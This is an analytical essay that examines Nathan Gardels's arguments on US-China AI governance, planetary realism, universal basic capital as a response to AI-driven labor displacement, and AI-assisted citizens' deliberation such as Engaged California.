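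Schmidt's view has since changed. In October 2026 he wrote an article for Foreign Affairs with the historian Niall Ferguson and the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen. According to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they think the two countries have opposite weaknesses, with America short of electricity and China short of advanced chips. They suggest arms control for models that are too capable at cyberattacks or biological design, but expect compliance to be hard to monitor.

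### Planetary realism

Gardels hopes for something more ambitious than arms control. In *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, which seems to date from November 2025, he predicts that people in the next century will probably look back on today's great-power rivalries as the "last hurrah" of a tribal past. As in his later Axial Age essay, he counts on technology to show people that the Earth is one system. His examples include Google's Earth AI, which can identify which Indian cities have the most people at risk from a coming flood, and Microsoft's Aurora, which predicts cyclone tracks and air quality better than existing forecasts and needs far less computing power.

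Gardels expects this knowledge to change politics. Traditional realpolitik secures the interests of one nation or bloc against the others. He wants to replace it with planetary realism, or "Gaiapolitik", which would aim at a livable biosphere for all. He considers this realistic because nations that depend on the same biosphere cannot be secure unless it stays livable.

However, a government can know that it shares a planet and still behave selfishly. It can use a better cyclone forecast to protect only its own coast. Better knowledge of the climate also does not change the fact that each country pays the full cost of its own emission cuts and receives only part of the benefit.

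Gardels does not name an institution that would carry out planetary realism, and there is no good candidate. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that international AI governance already has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies, none with binding authority. New organizations may also worsen the rivalry between the United States and China. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) describes how a Beijing-led AI alliance and Washington's restrictions on chips and models have deepened the dispute over who controls the technology. The rest of the world has little say in how AI is built or governed, as Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, so a deal between the two powers would not represent the planet as a whole.

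### "Why China Will Rule AI"

Gardels was much gloomier in September 2026, when he argued in *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) that open societies cannot control the most powerful AI models and that China can. He uses "rule" mainly to mean control, and he is not predicting that Chinese companies will win the market.

Gardels starts from the writer Moisés Naím's claim that power has become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose. Gardels thinks this is true in the West but not in China, where the Communist Party still holds all authority. In the West, scientists, popes and monarchs issue warnings that have no effect, legislators are slow and confused, and Trump calls the worries a "hoax". No institution can control AIs that can escape their confines. The best he can hope for, "if that", is that the companies will slow down voluntarily. The Party, by contrast, will align AI with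 its ideology and stop any superintelligent machine that threatens its rule.

Gardels has a point about speed, since Leicht and Singer (2026) argue in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that even governments cannot keep up with AI. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* says that the country already has a system for deciding which models may be released, which gives it a head start in that respect.

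His remaining hope for the West fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because he relies on chief executives to pause after saying that their calls for regulation look like a ruse to create a cartel. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang, whose essay Noema published the day after Gardels's, think such agreement is not enough, because each government fears the other will race ahead. American companies and officials use that fear to argue against binding regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes defense companies using it to ask for money.

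Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter would rather help catch a stag but will settle for a hare if he expects the others to desert. Such hunters need reassurance more than force, so Landemore and Tang do not conclude that only an all-powerful authority could stop the race. They propose independent inspections, with a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity as a witness that everyone can believe. This works only if the players would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. A government that expects to win, and to control what it has built, would keep racing even if everyone else slowed down. Beijing also seems unlikely to believe an assembly it did not control.

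### Does the West lack the authority?

Gardels exaggerates the weakness of open societies, and some of the evidence is in his own work. A few months earlier, he reported that the White House had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's powerful Fable 5 model and restored it only after a review. Compliance Week describes June 2026 as the month when Washington first governed models with dangerous hacking abilities. The US government therefore has the authority to act, but no settled law defines when it should use that authority.

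The European Union has such a law. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that escapes during testing, the kind of escape that worries Gardels. The Commission also cannot stop a company from training a model in California, even if it can keep that model out of the European market.

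Congress could go further, because it can regulate how American companies train their models as well as what they sell. It has not passed such a law. That is a political failure, but Gardels treats it as a permanent defect of open societies.

### How much does the Party control?

He also exaggerates China's control over AI. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it without the company. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable models and says that people anywhere in the world can download their systems. The Party can punish a company for releasing a model this way, but it can't take the model back. Gardels had praised open weights that summer as a source of Chinese soft power and warned about their misuse,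 but his argument that China has AI under control needs to account for them.

Gardels's best evidence for Chinese control is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, but Chen was asking for a system that did not yet exist. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for the system to be set up quickly, and adds that technology is outpacing existing laws, a complaint Western officials also make.

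Chen's list of threats is also mostly about people. He worries that hostile forces will use AI to spread political rumors, attack computer networks and steal secrets. Some of this is ordinary public safety, since everyone in China benefits if hackers can't shut down the power grid. But none of the headings Gardels gives, which run from political security to "military struggle", covers AI that escapes its makers. Gardels himself notes that official propaganda dismisses Western warnings about loss of control as "fear-mongering". He still infers from the list that the Party will stop a superintelligent machine from taking over, when the list is evidence only that it wants to keep its enemies from using one.

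Protecting the Party and making AI safe are different technical problems. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square might still break out of a test environment or help someone design a virus. The Party has a motive to prevent a machine from replacing it and can order a company to stop work, but ordering the company to build a controllable model won't work if nobody knows how. The Party also has reasons to let the work continue. China still plans to advance on all AI fronts, according to Cowhig (2026), who summarizes Chen's article in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

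Beijing may well extend its checks from political content to dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario where this happens after a Chinese model causes alarm. China could then move faster than Washington, and Gardels would look more prescient than he does now.

### Can the planetary and China arguments both be true?

The two positions are compatible if they describe different periods. Gardels expects planetary realism to prevail over a century or so, while the China essay is about the next few years. But he also wants cooperation now. In mid-2026 he wrote that there was no better time for America and China to adopt common guardrails, and in August he suggested that the time for a "synchronous global rethink" had arrived. A month later he said that no Western institution could impose control on AI. If that were true, Washington could not keep a promise to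 Beijing about what American companies would build, and Beijing would have little reason to make one in return.

His most recent account of world politics makes planetary realism look even further off. After Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, Gardels (2026) wrote in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta* that spheres of influence had replaced the rules-based order. Powers with separate spheres can still make deals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, but only if each can control its own side. Planetary realism can therefore work only if Gardels is wrong about open societies. He probably is, since the EU already has some of the powers he says they lack and the United States has improvised others.

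## What does he expect AI to do to work, wealth and democracy?

Gardels expects AI to shift income from people who work to people who own the machines, and he wants every citizen to become an owner. Well before ChatGPT, Gardels and Berggruen (2019) argued in *Renovating Democracy* that "digital capitalism", an economy driven by data, software and intelligent machines, is separating the creation of wealth from jobs and pay. A growing car maker in the 1950s had to hire more workers, and their unions could bargain for part of the profit. A company whose machines do the work can grow without hiring, so more of the gain goes to its shareholders.

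Governments usually address inequality through redistribution, taxing income and giving some of it to others. Gardels and Berggruen want to add pre-distribution, which spreads skills and ownership before the income is earned. Their main proposal is universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a share in "owning the robots". The book also calls for health care that does not depend on having a job, according to Noema's *Weekend Roundup*.

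The mechanism is fairly conventional. In a 2021 Q&A on Nicolas Berggruen's website, he and Gardels describe savings accounts for everyone, invested in something like a mutual fund. The Berggruen Institute also describes a plan to seed a Californian fund with shares from technology companies. The companies would get a tax break like the one for donors to nonprofit universities.

In the title of his interview with Berggruen about the book, Robert Scheer asks whether billionaires can be trusted to save democracy (ScheerPost, 2019). This objection doesn't refute anything, since a rich man can have a good idea about inequality. But universal basic capital is a comfortable reform for a billionaire if it gives poor people shares without taking much from the rich. Whether it does depends on the fund's size and who pays for it.

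### How much could a citizens' fund replace?

An example with invented numbers shows how large the fund would have to be. Suppose national income stays at 100, and wages fall from 60 to 50 as machines take over some of the work. Income from capital (profits, dividends, interest and rent) then rises from 40 to 50. A citizens' fund owns 20% of all capital throughout.

| | National income | Wages | Capital income | Fund's 20% | Wages plus fund |
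|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 68 |
| After, no growth | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| After, with growth | 120 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |

Without growth, workers lose 10 and the fund gains 2, which replaces a fifth of the lost wages. Every unit that leaves wages goes to capital, so a fund that owns a fifth of capital recovers a fifth of the loss. It would have to own half of all capital to recover half the loss. Full recovery would require it to own all capital, and few people would call that system capitalism.

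The fund looks better when compared with never having built one, because it then gives citizens an extra 10 in income, as much as the whole loss in wages. But most of that gain comes from giving them a fifth of the country's capital in the first place, which is expensive. If capital earns 5% a year, the capital in the first row is worth 800 and the fund's share is worth 160, more than a year and a half of national income.

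Growth from AI can make up for a fall in labor's share to half of national income. Without a fund, national income has to grow by 20%, to 120, to bring total wages back to 60. With the fund, growth of about 13% is enough to bring wages and fund income together back to 68. The danger is a large fall in labor's share with little growth, and a fund of this size would be a weak defense against that.

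These are also national totals, but the losses fall on particular people. The fund pays everyone the same dividend, so a translator who loses her job would get no more than a plumber whose wages have gone up. She would still need unemployment insurance and health care.

### Who would pay for it?

*Universal Basic Capital*, a later paper by Berggruen and Gardels that seems to date from late 2025, gives the fullest account of the funding. They admire Australia's superannuation system, a compulsory retirement savings scheme that since 1992 has grown larger than the country's annual GDP, which shows that a country can build a fund of the necessary size within a few decades. But the money comes from contributions linked to wages, which they expect AI to reduce, and they concede that a fund for everyone needs another source.

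One candidate is a "data dividend". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the idea in 2019 and then asked the Berggruen Institute to work out the details. The institute's consultants modeled a 1% tax on what large companies earn in California from targeted advertising, from selling personal data and from platforms such as eBay and Uber. The tax would have raised $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures.

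California has roughly 30 million adults, so the tax would put just $14 or so a year into each account. At a 5% return, thirty years of deposits would grow to about $930. Berggruen and Gardels point out that the rate could be higher and that AI has made the companies far more valuable since 2021, but even ten times the revenue would give each adult only $140 a year. They also admit that a state acting alone might drive companies away.

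Their other examples are accounts for children. Congress created "Trump Accounts" in 2025, with a $1,000 deposit from the government and a ban on withdrawals before 18. Senator Ted Cruz supports these accounts and Newsom supports a Californian college fund, which Berggruen and Gardels take as a sign that the idea appeals to both parties. But at 5% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years, while a family that also added the permitted maximum of $5,000 every year would end up with about $143,000. Accounts like these can easily widen the gap they are meant to close, since half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, according to a survey the two men cite.

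### Is it really different from a basic income?

Many people in Silicon Valley prefer a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Berggruen and Gardels call this a handout that breeds resentment and cannot replace the purpose people find in work. Their objection about purpose also applies to a dividend check.

They also say that a basic income does not change the process that the economist Thomas Piketty summarized as r > g. If the return on capital (r) exceeds the economy's growth rate (g), fortunes grow faster than incomes and inequality rises. But a basic income can change this if a tax on capital pays for it. Suppose capital earns 5%, the economy grows by 3%, and the state takes 40% of the return. Owners then keep 3%, which equals the growth rate. A citizens' fund funded by a technology tax is also redistribution, but people receive shares instead of cash.

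Still, shares have one advantage over cash payments. A government can cancel a benefit in its next budget, but it is much harder to take away property that people already hold. Britain's Child Trust Fund, for example, opened 6.3 million accounts. The government ended the scheme in 2011 to save money, but the existing accounts survived and were worth £9 billion by 2023.

The labor economist David Autor doubts this forecast. He argues that AI could rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do work that now requires an expert. Berggruen and Gardels reply that inequality would keep growing because owners would still do better than workers. They conclude this too quickly, because if Autor is right, wages and economic growth would rise together, and nobody can say in advance that returns on capital would stay ahead of growth. Broad ownership might still be worth having, but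 it would then be much less urgent.

### The two popes

Gardels has repeated the proposal for years with few changes, even after the rise of chatbots gave him a better example and a larger audience. He wrote in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup* in October 2019 that the old welfare state could not cope with robots that displace jobs. In *The Answer to Rising Inequality Isn’t Redistribution* he makes a pun that appears in nearly all these texts, that the way to fight inequality is to "spread the equity around".

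Gardels also appealed to Catholic teaching. In *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers, Pope Leo XIII said that the law should encourage as many people as possible to become owners. In May 2025, weeks after a new pope took the name Leo XIV, Gardels suggested in Noema's *How Pope Leo XIV Can Address Distributive Justice* that the new pope update this teaching with universal basic capital. The Berggruen Institute presented the idea at a Vatican conference that October.

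Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 25, 2026 (Schneider 2026, *Pope Leo XIV compares AI to the Industrial Revolution*). That week, Gardels wrote in *Pope Leo: AI Wealth Must Be Universally Shared* that the encyclical expresses the idea of "pre-distribution of wealth through universal basic capital".

Gardels is partly right. The pope says that justice concerns every phase of economic activity and that growth should include the poor "from the outset", which is pre-distribution in a broad sense. But none of the passages Gardels quotes proposes giving citizens shares. They name taxation, social protection and industrial policy, much of which Gardels would normally call redistribution. The 1891 encyclical supports his position better than the one he was celebrating.

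### Has it started to happen?

At first glance, American figures from late 2026 seem to confirm his expectations. The International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), Axios reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

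It is hard to say how much of this AI has caused. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganized any work around it, so AI can hardly explain the start of the decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more likely causes. Most of the gap between pay and productivity also opened before ChatGPT was released. Berggruen and Gardels cite figures showing that productivity has grown by 86% since 1979 and hourly pay by only 27%.

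There is better evidence about young workers. HSJ Chronicle (2026) describes a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, after controlling for other things that might affect a company's hiring. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer the same decline, and neither did young people in jobs with little exposure. A general slump would not produce this pattern, so AI is probably responsible for a good part of the decline. But these workers are too small a part of the labor force to account for much of the fall in labor's share of national income.

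Gardels also expects machines to raise output while wages lag behind, but the productivity boom is also missing so far. Output per hour rose by a respectable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". For now, the figures fit Gardels's prediction about labor's share, but they don't show that his explanation is right. That could change quickly, since the models are improving much faster than companies are learning to use them.

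### Repairing the public square

Gardels sees a parallel problem in politics. In *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving* (2025), he calls citizen participation the corollary of universal basic capital because it spreads power, just as universal basic capital spreads wealth from below.

Gardels's diagnosis of democracy also goes back to the 2019 book, where he and Berggruen argue that social media let more people take part in public debate than ever before but also split the public into tribes with their own facts. They conclude that a society with more participation needs stronger institutions to establish facts, weigh trade-offs and find agreement. Gardels has also written that citizens can live together in a democracy only if they can trust what they tell each other. He may blame the technology too much, since American politics was becoming more polarized long before Facebook, though few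 people would say that social media have helped.

By October 2026 he had widened the complaint. In *When The Present Eats The Future*, Gardels (2026) argues that elections, markets and culture all reward whatever people want now, so democracies cannot agree on long-term goals and stick to them. He says China can, though its consensus comes with repression. He reuses a sentence from the 2019 book contrasting an American president who fights his foes online with a Chinese leader who plans decades ahead, but changes the length of the Chinese plan from thirty years to fifty.

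Gardels wants the West to use assemblies of ordinary citizens rather than copy China. The members, often chosen by lot, would hear from experts and look for common ground. He thinks AI can help by letting thousands of people deliberate at once. Noema lists the subtitle of his August 14, 2026, editorial as "Technologies of disruption are also the platform for social consensus."

### The Los Angeles fire test

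His main American example is Engaged California, a state website for public deliberation that opened in early 2025. Gardels discloses in *Strengthening The Connective Tissue Of Democracy* that the Berggruen Institute spent two years helping to develop it with the governor's office and the Carnegie Endowment. The state had planned to start with social media rules for young people, but according to The Democracy Column, it switched to recovery from the Los Angeles fires weeks before the launch.

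People affected by the fires wrote down what they needed, AI sorted their comments into themes, and the participants discussed and ranked the resulting proposals. An approving op-ed in the Miami Herald says that more than 900 people took part, made over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 options. Gardels writes of "thousands of comments", which seems to be an exaggeration. The participants' priorities included burying power lines, improving the water supply in areas likely to burn and simplifying emergency communications. State and local agencies replied to each recommendation, saying what they were doing about it. About a week after the project finished, Gardels declared that it had "proven itself", when nobody could yet know whether the agencies would keep their promises.

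The main objection to using AI as an intermediary comes from Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, which argues that no automatic summary is neutral, because whoever condenses thousands of comments decides which ones officials will see. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that good tools preserve minority views that would otherwise get lost, and says that only AI can do this analysis at scale.

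In the fire test, neither the danger nor the benefit was very large. At two minutes per comment, one official could have read all 1,300 in about 43 hours, or a week or so of work, and checked the AI's summary against them. The objection becomes serious with a million comments, because no one could read them all to check the summary.

Fake comments are a bigger worry. Gardels says the Taiwanese platform that California modeled its own on can spot suspiciously similar submissions. That defense made sense when lobbyists pasted form letters, but a language model can write ten thousand comments that make the same demand in different words. Micah Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) in March, warns that governments must protect public deliberation from AI even as they use AI to improve it.

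The test was also too easy, so it doesn't show that deliberation can heal a divided society. The participants were volunteers who had been through the same disaster, and people who have just lost their homes to a fire need little persuading that power lines belong underground. Gardels cites the political scientist James Fishkin, who has found over thirty years that polarization fades when citizens deliberate in a structured way. But it fades among those who take part, and they can be few. The permanent citizens' assembly in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has 30 members at a time, while everyone else still reads the same social media as before.

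Gardels admits that most assemblies can only advise, and in *Government ‘With’ The People* he warns that citizens will dismiss participation as a "performative ploy" if it has no effect. He prefers the Paris model, in which 100 residents chosen by lot worked with politicians and civil servants on a bill about homelessness and greener streets, and the city council passed it.

California is now running a harder test, on a subject close to Gardels's own. From May 7 to July 2, 2026, Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) asked residents how AI might affect their jobs, and small group discussions followed. ArcaMax's version of the op-ed on the fires says that a random, representative group would join these discussions and that outside scholars evaluate each round. Californians disagree sharply about AI and stand to gain or lose very different amounts from it, so an agreement among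 them would be much better evidence for Gardels than the agreement about power lines.
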